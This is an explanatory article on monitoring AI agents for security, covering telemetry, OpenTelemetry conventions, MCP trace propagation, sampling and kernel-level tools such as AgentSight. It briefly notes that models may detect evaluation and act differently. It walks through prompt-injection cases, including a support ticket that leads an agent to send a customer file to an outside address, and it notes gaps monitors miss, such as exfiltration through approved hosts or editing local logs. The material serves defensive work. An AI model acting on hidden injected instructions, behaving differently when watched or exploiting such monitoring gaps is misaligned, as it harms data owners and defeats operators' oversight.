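# Continuous observability of AI systems as a security practice

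## What observing an AI system means and what can be recorded

Continuous observability is a security practice in which the operators of an AI system record what each part of it does while it runs, and examine the records soon enough to catch an attack or a misbehaving component. These records, called telemetry, include logs (entries describing single events), metrics (numbers such as response times or error counts) and traces. A trace records one run from start to finish as a series of timed steps called spans. A system's observability is the degree to which someone can work out what it is doing from its telemetry.

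Much of the recent interest concerns agents, which are language models that work towards a goal in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again. The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, runs the loop and carries out the model's tool calls, which are requests to do something such as run a command or read a file. A run is one execution of an agent on one task. An agent on someone's own machine typically acts with that person's privileges, as *AgentSpy* (2026) points out, so a mistaken or manipulated tool call can do anything that person could do.

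Microsoft's guidance on secure development gives the example of an email agent that asks a research agent to look something up on the web. The research agent fetches a page in which an attacker has hidden instructions, and passes the text back as trusted input. The email agent then follows the instructions and forwards sensitive documents to outsiders. This is prompt injection, in which a model reads content containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user. The usual health metrics stay normal during the attack because every request succeeds and nothing crashes.

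Those health metrics belong to monitoring in the older sense. O'Reilly's *What Is Observability?*, a book chapter for software engineers, describes monitoring as watching for failures that someone has already predicted. Staff pick a metric, set a threshold and wait for an alert. The chapter calls a system observable if its engineers can explain any state it gets into, however novel, without shipping new code to investigate it. Vendors of observability tools wrote the chapter and have some interest in separating the two terms, but the distinction is useful in security because attackers look for failures that nobody predicted. Not everyone uses the terms this way. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) uses "monitoring" for any measurement after a system goes into operation, which covers both senses.

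AI systems need to be observed after release even if they were tested beforehand. Rao and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drawing on three workshops and 87 papers, point out that tests run in controlled environments, unlike real use. A model may also behave differently given the same input twice, so a passed test is only a sample of its behaviour. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may act differently in deployment.

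### Where the idea comes from

The word comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines. In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, asked when an observer can reconstruct the full internal state of a system from measurements of its output. In the simplest case the state is a list of *n* numbers, *x*, which a matrix Φ carries forward one step at a time, and an instrument reads a single combination of them:

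*x*(*k*+1) = Φ*x*(*k*),  *y*(*k*) = *b*·*x*(*k*)

Kalman proved that the observer can recover the whole state if and only if the *n* vectors *b*Φ⁻¹, *b*Φ⁻², …, *b*Φ⁻ⁿ are linearly independent, meaning that each reading adds information the others lack. For example, the state of a car moving at constant speed is its position and its speed. Two position readings are enough to calculate the speed, but no number of speedometer readings will give the position, because every reading is the same. More data from the same instrument does not help if the instrument is in the wrong place, and this problem often arises with AI systems.

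In computer security, Denning (1987) proposed a system for detecting break-ins as they happened, on the hypothesis that violations show up as abnormal patterns in a computer's audit records. Denning's model keeps statistical profiles of how each subject (such as a user) normally behaves towards each object (such as a file). A record of normal behaviour used to measure departures is now called a baseline. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) built baselines for individual programs from their system calls. A system call is a request from a program to the operating system, for example to open a file. They found that short sequences of these calls separated normal from abnormal operation well for several common UNIX programs. They collected normal behaviour both by exercising each program artificially and by tracing it in live use.

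The use of "continuous" here owes much to government guidance. In *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (NIST Special Publication 800-137), Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues (2011) defined continuous monitoring as "maintaining ongoing awareness of information security, vulnerabilities, and threats" to support decisions about risk. They noted that all data is collected at intervals, so monitoring is "continuous" if the intervals are short enough for the decisions that depend on it. Those intervals must be much shorter for an agent that can copy a database in a minute than for a federal agency that reviewed its systems once a year.

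Most of the 2011 guidance is about whether controls, meaning safeguards such as access rules, still work. TaoSecurity's blog post *Control "Monitoring" is Not Threat Monitoring* (2009) had already objected to this emphasis in an earlier NIST draft. It argued that checking one's own safeguards is different from looking for intruders, and that only looking for intruders would make a difference against modern adversaries. The same objection applies to AI, since an audit may confirm that a company has switched on logging for its agents even if nobody has searched the logs for an attack.

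### The parts of an AI system

Each part of an AI system leaves its own kind of record. The system contains ordinary code, including the harness and its dependencies (other people's packages that the code relies on). It also contains at least one model, its prompts, the data that moves through the system, and often an agent with tools.

| Part | What operators can record | A security question for the record |
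|---|---|---|
| Code and dependencies | Package versions, new files, processes, outgoing connections | Has an updated package begun to read passwords or contact an unfamiliar server? |
| Model | Model version, response times, tokens (units of text) consumed, scores on repeated quality checks | Has the model's behaviour changed when nobody meant to change it? |
| Prompts | Account identity, standing instructions, user prompts, responses | Is one account working towards an attack through many harmless-looking requests? |
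| Data flows | Every document or web page retrieved, its source, who asked for it, where it went next | Which files did an assistant open, and on whose behalf? |
| Agent and tools | Tool calls with their arguments and results, stated reasoning, permissions in force | Did the agent do something that it had no authority to do? |

Records are more useful when an investigator can link them. In ordinary web software, one request leads to one outcome, and a single trace covers both. A conversation with a model can become harmful gradually, even if each message looks innocent by itself, so Microsoft recommends using a stable identifier for the whole conversation. For agents, it recommends linking records over a period as long as the system's memory. It also recommends recording where each piece of the model's input came from and the level of trust the system assigned to it. In the email example,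 that record would let an investigator trace the leak back to a web page. Engineers also need different products to describe the same event in the same way, so the OpenTelemetry conventions provide a shared format for traces.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and compared sixteen methods of recording agents in detail. The methods commonly recorded inputs, outputs and timings, but fewer kept the agent's reasoning or the permissions that governed its actions. According to the survey, software can detect a tool call as it happens, but someone has to deliberately expose the reasoning and attach the permission to the action. If a log shows that an agent deleted a folder but not what it was allowed to delete, a security team cannot tell from the log whether anything went wrong.

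Fuller records capture more of people's private information, since prompts and retrieved documents contain it. Participants in the NIST workshops repeatedly raised the conflict between privacy and visibility, and Rao and colleagues list it among the barriers to monitoring. Operators cannot always resolve it by recording less, because the EU AI Act requires logging for some systems.

### Vantage points

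Where operators collect telemetry (the vantage point) limits what they can learn from it, much as the choice of instrument does in Kalman's account of observability.

Most methods in the survey by Wang, Sun and colleagues record from inside the agent's own software, usually the harness. An operator can then read the prompts, the responses and each tool call with its arguments, all linked to the task that led to them. If an agent runs a script, however, the harness records the command and whatever text the script prints, but not what the script did to the machine. *Agent-Warden* (2026) lists the usual omissions: scripts written during the run, compiled programs, and child processes (programs started by other programs) that nobody has set up to report. Commercial trace platforms also tend to cover a single application, according to *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*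 (2026), so the record can stop when an agent acts through another company's service. Keeping the log on the agent's own machine is another weakness, because an agent with the user's privileges may be able to alter any log file that the user could alter.

Agents can also be observed from the operating system, a layer below the application. Every program must go through it to open a file, start a process or reach the network, whether or not the program's author wanted to leave a record. Several tools now monitor agents at this level. This works well for flat prohibitions. *AgentSpy*, for example, applies fixed rules to system calls and can report a violation from a single call that reads a private key. The purpose of an action is harder to establish. *AgentLoupe* (2026) describes an attack in which an agent adds an entry to the machine's scheduler, which later opens a connection to the attacker.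 Recording in the application captures the original exchange and the new entry but misses the connection. Recording in the operating system captures the connection and the write to the scheduler's file, but whether that write is malicious depends on the request behind it, which is in the application's log.

Operators can monitor egress, the network traffic leaving a system for the outside. They can see destinations, times and volumes for every machine behind the same gateway, including machines with no recording software installed. Encryption usually hides the contents, and some actions, such as deleting local files, produce no traffic. Some organisations route tool calls through their own gateway, which can read them, but it records only the calls that take that route.

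The company that serves a model sees the prompts and responses for every account, which none of its customers can, so it can notice when several accounts are working on the same attack. It may also hold reasoning that the customer can't read, since some providers return the reasoning steps encrypted, as *AgentSpy* notes. But the provider learns about events on the customer's machine only through what the harness sends back, and it can't see what an attacker does with another company's model.

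The last vantage point is the model's internal states, the numbers it computes to produce each word. These include logits, the model's scores for every possible next token. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording logits and other internal states, which could reveal uncertainty or a faulty step of reasoning before it shows in the output. An operator must run the model to do this, so the method suits models with downloadable weights and is mostly unavailable to customers of a commercial service. Internal states also don't show what a command did after it left the model.

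Combining records from two vantage points would fill many of these gaps, but Wang, Sun and colleagues found only a few methods that do so. Records from outside the agent lack context, so someone has to work out which agent and which request caused a given connection. Doing this on a machine running twenty agents at once is a research problem in itself.

### Why agents strain older methods

Baselines like those of Hofmeyr and colleagues work because a conventional program has a limited range of behaviour. A mail server does much the same things every day. A coding agent may run a compiler on one task and a web browser on the next, and it may take different steps when given the same task again. *AgentTrace* (2026) states that existing security and audit tools assume deterministic behaviour or a bounded set of actions, and that agents offer neither. Coarser baselines are still possible. Microsoft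 suggests counting tool calls, documents retrieved and tokens consumed, and alerting on large departures from the baseline. These counts would probably catch an agent that downloads a thousand files but miss one that forwards a single wrong file.

Agents also write code and run it immediately. Conventional defences often compare a program with a list of known good or known bad ones, and a script the agent has just written is on neither list. Prompt injection adds a third difficulty because the attack is a sentence in English, or any other language the model reads, so there is no malicious program for a scanner to find. The sentence may sit in an email among hundreds of harmless ones.

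Even without an attacker, an agent can do the wrong thing through a series of successful operations. Wang, Pei and colleagues describe a medical scheduling agent whose user wants to move an appointment but keep the old slot until a new one is confirmed. The agent cancels the appointment first and then finds no other slot free. Every tool call returns a success code, so a detector that looks for errors would miss the mistake. To recognise that the calls were made in the wrong order, a reviewer has to understand what the user asked for.

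Operators have therefore turned to reviewing models, which are language models that read another system's records and flag what looks wrong. Wang, Pei and colleagues tested the approach on 32 small tasks, each repeated three times, and planted faults in 72 of the 96 runs. Their detector, built on a language model, read the agent's messages, tool calls and results during each run. It flagged all 72 faulty runs and none of the 24 clean ones. Because the workflows were short and the researchers planted the faults themselves, the perfect score is weak evidence of how the detector would perform against an adversary who is trying to hide. A reviewing model is also exposed to prompt injection, because it has to read text that an attacker may have written.

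### Judging whether it works

Coverage is the share of runs, components and actions that are both recorded by telemetry and examined by reviewers. If a company records 90 per cent of its agents' runs and its reviewers examine half of those, it covers 45 per cent of runs, but its coverage of the actions inside them may be far lower.

The speed of detection also matters, and the fair way to measure it is from the first sign of trouble in the records to the moment when a person or a reviewing model notices. In an experiment by Wang, Pei and colleagues, when repair began only after a run had ended, the final result was correct in 99 per cent of cases, but half of the runs had still carried out an unsafe operation along the way. Interrupting the agent mid-run raised the share of safe runs from 50 to 87.5 per cent. In the remaining failures, the agent did something irreversible before the next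 checkpoint.

False alarms limit how much a team can review. Suppose a company has 100,000 runs a day, ten of them malicious, and its detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. Its staff would face about 1,000 false alarms a day and at most ten true ones. A small trial cannot rule this out, because a detector that raises no false alarms in 24 harmless runs could still have a true false alarm rate of 10%.

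The last measure is whether anyone acted, by stopping the run, revoking a password or closing an account. In 2011, Dempsey and colleagues included responding to findings among the six steps of continuous monitoring. At the NIST workshops in 2025, one participant said it was still unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

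## A shared format for recording agent runs: the OpenTelemetry conventions

The records of an agent's run usually come from several pieces of software that different people wrote, such as the harness, the library that calls the model and the server that provides a tool. An investigator needs these records in one format to search them together. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides a shared format for software in general. It publishes instrumentation, which is code that developers add to a program to produce logs, metrics and traces. It also publishes a protocol for sending these records to a backend, the system that stores and searches them.

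Two teams can both produce valid OpenTelemetry data and still mean different things by a "model call", as Wang (2026) of the vendor TrueFoundry points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*. To make records comparable, the OpenTelemetry project also publishes semantic conventions, which set the names of the things a program may record and define what each name means.

Before 2024 nobody had agreed on such names for language models. Each maker of tracing tools invented its own, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026), a talk by an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog. In April 2024 OpenTelemetry set up a working group on generative AI, at first only to standardise the record of a single call to a model. *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (Greptime, 2026), a history by a database vendor, describes version 1.37 of the conventions,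 from mid-2025, as the turning point. Earlier versions produced a separate event for every message, so a long conversation left many small records that were hard to search. Version 1.37 grouped the messages into three fields for standing instructions, input and output. Later versions added conventions for agents' tool servers (1.39) and document retrieval (1.40).

The conventions are in use but unfinished. In May 2026 the project still marked them "Development", meaning that the definitions may change. It then moved them from its main collection to their own repository. Within weeks, Ecosyste.ms (2026), an index of open-source software, listed 123 open issues there. Wang reports that on 21 August 2026 the new repository still had the Development label and had not made an official release. The last numbered version to contain the definitions is therefore 1.41. An operator who adopts them should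 record which version each program follows.

### Spans and attributes

The conventions arrange a run's spans in a tree and give each span a set of named values called attributes. Three types of span make up most of an agent's trace.

| Span | What it records | Main attributes |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | One run of an agent, from request to final answer | `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.version`, `gen_ai.conversation.id` |
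| `chat` | One call to a model | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model`, `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens`, `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` |
| `execute_tool` | One tool call | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` |

The attribute `gen_ai.operation.name` gives the type of each span. The conventions record the requested model separately from the model that answered, because a provider may serve a more specific version. The finish reason is `tool_calls` if the model stopped to use a tool and `stop` if it had finished its answer.

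Each span also has a kind. `INTERNAL` means the step ran inside the recording program, and `CLIENT` means the program called something outside itself. An agent built with a framework such as LangChain normally runs in the same process as its caller, so its `invoke_agent` span is `INTERNAL`. If another company hosts the agent, the span is `CLIENT`, and the caller may never see what happened inside the agent.

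OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires only two attributes on every agent span, the operation name and the model provider. It calls for others, such as the conversation identifier, when they are available. Prompts, responses and standing instructions are "Opt-In", so instrumentation leaves them out unless someone turns them on. The document has no attribute for the permissions in force or for how much the system trusted an input. Operators who want to record either must define their own attributes. Microsoft's guidance recommends recording the level of trust.

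### Carrying the trace from one process to the next

The harness's instrumentation creates a trace identifier when a run begins. Inside one process it keeps the identifier in memory and stamps it on every new span. When the work moves to another process, the identifier has to travel with the request. The web standards body W3C defined a text format for this, Trace Context, whose main field is `traceparent`:

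`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The string has four parts, according to DZone: a version number, a 16-byte trace identifier, the 8-byte identifier of the parent span and a set of flags. The receiving program gives its own span the same trace identifier and records the sender's span as the parent. The backend can then join the two spans, even if they came from different machines.

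Web requests carry `traceparent` in a header, but many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. Some MCP servers are local programs that exchange messages without web headers, so the conventions put `traceparent` inside the message, in a field named `_meta`. The MCP project added the key names to its specification for the July 2026 release (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It also deprecated MCP's own logging feature and named OpenTelemetry as the replacement for structured records.

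Sub-agents are recorded the same way. If an agent starts another in the same process, the second `invoke_agent` span sits beneath the first. If the sub-agent runs elsewhere, the request has to carry the identifier. This link matters for security because a compromised agent can lead others to take unauthorised actions, as Wang, Pei and colleagues note. Without it, an investigator would see the second agent do something harmful but have no record of which agent made the request.

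The identifier gets lost in several ways:

- **Nobody passes it on.** By default the MCP client and server produce separate traces, according to the documentation of Langfuse, a tracing product.
- **The two sides use different names.** The Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to agents, gives the example of one program writing `_meta.traceparent` while the other uses `_meta.otel.traceparent`.
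- **The server ignores it.** MCP's official kit for the Ruby language delivers the identifier untouched but does not include OpenTelemetry, as Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* explains. The developer of each server has to connect the two.
- **The other spans are in someone else's backend.** A server that another company runs may record everything correctly and send it only to its owner.

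The July 2026 release also removed sessions, a second way of linking calls. Until then, a remote MCP server could issue a session identifier that every later request had to repeat, and OpenTelemetry had an attribute for it, `mcp.session.id`. The Model Context Protocol project removed sessions so that any copy of a server could answer any request. Detection rules that grouped calls by session now have to group them by trace or conversation.

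Trace identifiers also don't verify who sent a message. Any program that can write to the field can attach its spans to another run's trace, so investigators should treat spans from an untrusted server as that server's unverified report of events.

### One attack as a trace

Suppose a company runs an agent called support-triage, which reads customers' tickets and prepares replies. An attacker submits a ticket with a hidden instruction to open another customer's file and send it to a web address. The agent obeys, and its trace looks like this:

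| Span | Parent | Start | Name | Relevant attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.0 s | `invoke_agent support-triage` | `gen_ai.conversation.id` = conv_81 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 s | `chat example-model` | Finish reason `tool_calls` |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 s | `execute_tool read_ticket` | `acme.trust` = untrusted |
| 4 | 1 | 1.8 s | `chat example-model` | Finish reason `tool_calls` |
| 5 | 1 | 3.2 s | `tools/call open_customer_file` (client) | `acme.data` = private |
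| 6 | 5 | 3.3 s | `tools/call open_customer_file` (server) | `mcp.method.name` = tools/call |
| 7 | 1 | 3.9 s | `chat example-model` | Finish reason `tool_calls` |
| 8 | 1 | 5.6 s | `execute_tool web_request` | `acme.egress` = true; `server.address` = collect.example.net |
| 9 | 1 | 6.0 s | `chat example-model` | Finish reason `stop` |

The customer files are behind an MCP server, so spans 5 and 6 follow MCP's naming format, and span 6 appears in this trace only because `traceparent` reached the server. No span records an error. The company defined the attributes beginning with `acme.` and can assign them by tool, because everything `read_ticket` returns comes from outsiders and everything in a customer file is private.

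If the backend stores spans as rows in a table, with a column for each attribute, this query finds the attack:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT a.trace_id
FROM spans AS a
JOIN spans AS b
  ON b.trace_id = a.trace_id AND b.start_time >= a.end_time
JOIN spans AS c
  ON c.trace_id = a.trace_id AND c.start_time >= b.end_time
WHERE a.trust = 'untrusted'
  AND b.data = 'private'
  AND c.egress = TRUE
  AND c.server_address NOT IN (SELECT host FROM approved_hosts);
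```

The query looks for three spans in the same trace, each starting after the previous one ended: one that reads untrusted text, one that opens private data and one that sends a request to an outside address. Spans 3, 5 and 8 match. The last line excludes requests to approved hosts. Without it, the query would flag nearly every run, because a support agent reads tickets, opens files and contacts the company's mail service all day. However, the exclusion also means that the query misses an attacker who sends the data through an approved host, such as a file-sharing service that the staff also use.

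The rule doesn't need to specify the order of the first two steps. An agent that opened the customer file first and the ticket second could leak the file just as easily, because the model keeps what it read earlier in the run. A safer version would only require that both steps come before the web request. Neither version catches an agent that saves the instruction to memory and acts on it in a later run, because the two runs have different trace identifiers.

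Another limit is that instrumentation normally sends a span to the backend after the step has finished, so an alert on span 8 arrives after the data has left. A harness that ran the same check before each web request could block the one that sends the data.

### What the default settings leave out

A match shows that the agent had the opportunity to leak data. To find out whether it did, an investigator would need to read the ticket and the arguments of the web request, but default settings would record neither. According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, a guide from May 2026, instrumentation records model names, token counts and durations by default, but not prompt content or tool arguments. In the Copilot assistant for the VS Code editor, a developer has to turn on the `captureContent` setting to record them.

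The query could still partly work. It needs the destination of the request and the company's three labels, which depend only on the tool. The destination would normally be among the tool's arguments, but separate instrumentation for web requests can record it. Token counts are also a weak hint, because a model has to write out whatever it sends as an argument. A long customer file would therefore increase the output token count of span 7.

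Instrumentation omits content by default to protect privacy, but according to Greptime, the conventions give operators three options: record no content, attach it to the spans, or store it separately and leave only a reference on the span. Everyone with access to the traces can see attached content, and that may include most of a company's engineers. Separate storage can have its own access rules and deletion dates, and the conventions recommend it for sensitive data or large volumes. It suits security teams best, provided that the content is kept long enough for an investigation. Privacy law may limit how long it can be kept.

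Even with content recording switched on, different products produce different records. In May 2026, VS Code's Copilot produced traces, metrics and events for every interaction. OpenAI's Codex exported events and metrics, as did Anthropic's Claude Code, which also had traces in beta. The query above needs traces, so a company using all three products could not have applied it equally to each.

### Names that change without warning

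Many of the tools that produce the records follow the conventions only partly. Groves compared more than a dozen and found several kinds of mismatch. Spring AI, a Java framework, used the right names but sent every value as text, so a backend had to convert "42" into a number before it could add up tokens. OpenLIT attached tool calls to the parent span instead of giving each its own, so a query that looks for three separate spans would fail. Langfuse and OpenInference replaced the standard names with their own. Datadog competes with some of these products and Groves presents the ranking as personal, but anyone can check the specific faults by looking at the output. The tools change often, so some will have changed since May 2026.

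Even OpenTelemetry's own Python instrumentation produced an old version of the conventions by default, to avoid breaking existing dashboards. Operators had to set the variable `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` to get the new version. Two services in the same company may therefore record the model's provider under different attribute names, `gen_ai.system` in the old version and `gen_ai.provider.name` in the new.

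Groves warns that such mismatches put zeros in dashboards without raising an error. This is worse for security than for performance, because an engineer who sees that a busy service used no tokens will suspect a fault, but a query for attacks returns nothing on most days anyway. If an update renames one attribute, the query can stop working without anyone noticing. Groves recommends inspecting the raw spans and checking them with Weaver, an OpenTelemetry tool that compares attributes with the official list. An operator could also submit a harmless test ticket containing a hidden instruction every day and confirm that the query finds it.

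Some instrumentation relies on other software's private code, which was never meant for outside use. Strands Agents, a framework from Amazon, links the traces of some MCP servers by altering private code in the official `mcp` package. That code is stable only in version 1, so Strands changes only that version. Version 2 passes on the trace identifier without these changes.

### How much to keep

Recording everything takes a lot of space. If a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day, with 50 calls per run and 20 KB of content per call, each run produces 50 × 20 KB = 1 MB. That adds up to 100 GB a day, or 3 TB over thirty days.

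The figure assumes that the company stores each piece of text once. However, the attribute `gen_ai.input.messages` holds the whole chat history sent to the model, which grows with every step the agent takes. If all 50 calls go to the model, each adds 20 KB and the instrumentation records the full history every time, one run produces 20 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 25,500 KB. The daily total is then about 2.5 TB, roughly 25 times the original figure. Separate storage avoids most of this increase if it keeps only one copy of each message. Some instrumentation can shorten long messages instead, but the text it removes may contain the attacker's hidden instruction.

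Engineers often save space by keeping a random sample of traces. A 1% sample would leave this company with 1,000 runs and 1 GB a day, which is plenty to estimate typical response times. But it would have a 99% chance of missing an attack that happens in a single run. If an attacker repeats the attack in *n* runs, the chance of keeping at least one of them is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for 10 runs, 50% for 69 and 95% for 299.

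Selecting more carefully which runs to keep hardly helps if the choice is made when a run starts. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that instrumentation should supply when a span begins so that software can decide what to keep: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. In the support-ticket attack, all five would be the same as in any other run, because the agent had not yet read the ticket.

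The alternative, called tail sampling, is to decide whether to keep a run after it ends. A program holds each run's spans until the run is over, applies rules such as the query above, and keeps every run that matches along with a random 1% of the rest. If 0.5% of runs match, the company keeps about 1,500 runs a day, or 1.5 GB. If an average run lasts ten minutes, about 700 are in progress at any time, so the program holds at most 700 MB of content, which is manageable. The program also needs a time limit, because some runs crash or never finish.

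Tail sampling keeps the attacks that match its rules. The record of a new kind of attack still has only a 1% chance of being kept, so it will probably be gone when investigators learn of the attack weeks later. For security, it is therefore better to keep the full content of all runs for a few weeks, and the spans without content for longer. At roughly 1 KB per span without content, 5 million spans a day take 5 GB, and a year of them takes less than 2 TB.

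### AgentTrace and the limits of the harness

The conventions specify the format of a record, but someone still has to write the code that produces it. *AgentTrace*, a design published in February 2026 by three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, shows how to add that code to a Python agent without editing the agent. When the program starts, *AgentTrace* replaces each of the agent's public functions with a wrapper. The wrapper records the time and a summary of the arguments, runs the original function, and then records the result and the duration, or the error if there was one.

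The design sorts records into three "surfaces". The operational surface consists of these function calls. The cognitive surface holds prompts, responses and any reasoning, which the software finds by looking for markers such as "thinking" tags. The contextual surface covers the agent's interactions with outside systems, such as web requests and database queries, which *AgentTrace* records using OpenTelemetry's existing instrumentation of common Python libraries. All three share a trace identifier, so an investigator could go from a line of reasoning to the web request that followed it. The reasoning is the main addition to an ordinary trace, but it is available only if the model's provider returns it.

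The paper contains no experiments, so it is best read as a design that others could build and test. It describes the overhead as minimal but gives no measurements, and it does not test whether the logs help anyone detect an attack. It also calls itself the first open standard for structured agent logging, although OpenTelemetry's working group had started almost two years earlier.

If *AgentTrace* can't reach the backend, it writes to a local file and lets the agent continue. This is sensible for debugging, since a logging fault should not stop the work, but it would need to change for security use because an attacker who controls the agent could block the connection and then edit the file. An operator worried about this could make the harness pause the agent whenever its records stop arriving.

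Like other recording inside the harness, *AgentTrace* can't record what a script does when the agent runs it. Suppose the hidden instruction in the ticket had told the agent to write and run a short script that sent out the customer's file. The trace would show an `execute_tool` span for a shell command, with no web request or outside address, so the query would return nothing. Only a recorder outside the harness, for example in the operating system, would record the connection.

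## Watching an agent from the operating system: AgentSight and its successors

A recorder in the operating system would capture the connection that the attacker's script makes, but not why the agent ran the script. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent whose user asks it to tidy up some code. While looking for documentation, the agent reads a hidden instruction on a web page and follows it, adding a backdoor, a concealed way into the program. The harness logs a successful tool call to run a script, and the operating system logs a shell writing to a file. Both logs are accurate, but neither shows that the change had nothing to do with the user's request.

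The harness log records the agent's intent, meaning the requests and replies that led to an action, and the system log records the action's effects. An investigator needs both. For example, Li, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) that if an agent deletes a file, low-level records alone can't show whether a user requested the deletion or a poisoned document influenced the agent.

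*AgentSight*, an open-source tool from August 2025, records both kinds of evidence from outside the agent and then matches them. Alibaba Cloud's *Using AgentSight* (2026) describes a tool of the same name that comes with the company's version of Linux.

### Reading the kernel and the encrypted traffic

The kernel, the core of an operating system, carries out the system calls that programs make. On Linux, a program normally calls `execve` to start another program, `openat` to open a file and `connect` to reach another machine. A script that sends out a customer's file makes these calls regardless of the language it's written in.

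*AgentSight* records the calls with eBPF, a Linux technology that lets an administrator load small programs into the running kernel without modifying or restarting it. The administrator attaches each program to a hook, such as the start of a `connect` call, and the kernel runs the program every time that event occurs. A fault inside the kernel could crash the whole machine, so a component called the verifier first checks that the program will finish and will access only permitted memory. According to *AgentLoupe*, each eBPF program has only 512 bytes of stack, its main working memory. The programs therefore do simple work in the kernel and pass events through a buffer to an ordinary program for further processing.

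The messages between the agent and its model are harder to record because they are encrypted with TLS, which also protects secure websites. The agent passes each request as readable text to `SSL_write`, a function in an encryption library such as OpenSSL, and receives the decrypted reply from `SSL_read`. eBPF can attach to functions in ordinary programs as well as to the kernel, and *AgentSight* uses it to copy the text at these two points. It doesn't break the encryption, and the agent's developers don't have to change anything.

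The recorder has to find the two functions. Claude Code and many other agents carry their own copy of the library inside the program file, where a tool that checks only the system's shared copy would miss it. AgentSight now searches the program file when it starts a recording, according to the project's documentation (eunomia-bpf, *AgentSight*).

### Matching intent to action

The copied conversation forms one stream of events and the system calls form another. A busy machine makes many system calls, most of them unrelated to the agent, so *AgentSight* filters them inside the kernel. It tracks a group of processes that begins with the agent's own and grows to include any process that a member starts. The filter discards events from all other processes. This method records commands that a fixed list, though simpler, would miss.

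An ordinary program then links each remaining action to a reply from the model, using three signals. Process lineage shows which process started which, back to the agent. Timing links an action to a reply that arrived before it within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. The third signal is a match between the reply's text and a system call's arguments, such as a file name, command or web address.

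In the support-ticket attack, the two streams might look like this if the agent ran a script:

| Time after the reply | Stream | Event | Signals that link it to the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Conversation | The model's reply asks the harness to run `tidy.sh` | |
| 40 ms | System calls | The harness starts a shell with the argument `tidy.sh` | Lineage, timing, argument |
| 60 ms | System calls | A program started by the shell opens the customer's file | Lineage, timing |
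| 1,200 ms | System calls | Another program started by the shell connects to collect.example.net | Lineage |

The connection falls outside the time window, but process lineage still links it to the agent. If the model wrote the script, the web address also appears in one of the model's earlier replies.

Each signal can mislead when used alone. An agent may run several tasks at once, an unrelated action may fall inside the window, and a common file name may match by coincidence. A link is more convincing when the signals agree, but it is still an inference.

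Finally, *AgentSight* formats the linked events as a log and sends them to a reviewing model, which is told to act as a security analyst and returns an explanation and a confidence score. The review runs separately so that the agent never has to wait for it, but this means a warning may arrive after data has left the system.

### One attack and no harmless runs

Zheng and colleagues tested detection by asking a coding agent to download and build a small project. The project's instructions sent the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent then read the machine's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. *AgentSight* recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The reviewing model gave the trace a high score for a likely attack because the actions did not fit the agent's stated goal.

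Two other cases concerned wasted work. In one, a research agent kept repeating a web search that contained the same mistake, and the reviewing model identified the loop. In the other, six coding agents working on the same project delayed each other by locking files. No single agent's log would have shown why they were waiting.

These cases show that the method works from start to finish, but they provide almost no evidence about detection rates. A tool that caught only half of all attacks would pass a test with a single attack half the time. The researchers also reported no harmless runs that could have revealed false alarms. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) notes that the project did not release matching harmless and malicious sessions for testing detectors, so other teams can't easily measure detection and false alarm rates themselves.

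### When the trail leads through a file

Lineage and timing work best when an action happens soon after the model's reply and inside the agent's group of processes. But an agent can leave behind a file that an unrelated program uses hours later, as in the scheduler attack. *AgentSight*'s filter would discard the later action because the agent did not start that program. Widening the time window to several hours would not help, because it would link the reply to almost everything on the machine.

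Two tools from autumn 2026 preserve the connection by marking the file itself. They track provenance, the origin of a piece of data or a process.

*Agent-Warden*, published in September, gives every process and ordinary file a mark, τ, of 0 or 1. The agent starts with 1 and everything else with 0. Each event the tool tracks has a source *u* and a destination *v*, and the tool updates the destination's mark:

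τ(*v*) ← τ(*v*) OR τ(*u*)

A marked process passes its mark to any process it starts and any file it writes. A marked file passes its mark to any process that reads it. When a marked process ends, it passes its mark back to the process that started it. Renaming a file doesn't remove the mark, because the kernel attaches the mark to the file's internal record, not its name.

In the test, an agent's script wrote and renamed a file, which a separate program that the agent had not started later read. A Langfuse trace, recorded inside the agent's software, contained nothing about that program. *Agent-Warden* reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of two tool versions and two processor types. All the runs used the same scripted scenario, so the result shows that the tracking is repeatable but not how well it works on varied tasks. Because the tool doesn't read prompts,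 it can show that a file came from the agent but not which request led to it. Restarting the machine also erases the marks the tool uses for tracking.

*AgentLoupe*, from October, replaces the single mark with a number for each exchange with the model. It copies the conversation at the encryption library, as *AgentSight* does, and assigns a new number when it detects a new prompt. It then labels processes, files and network connections with that number. When the scheduler later runs the attacker's script, the resulting connection has the number of the exchange in which the agent wrote the script.

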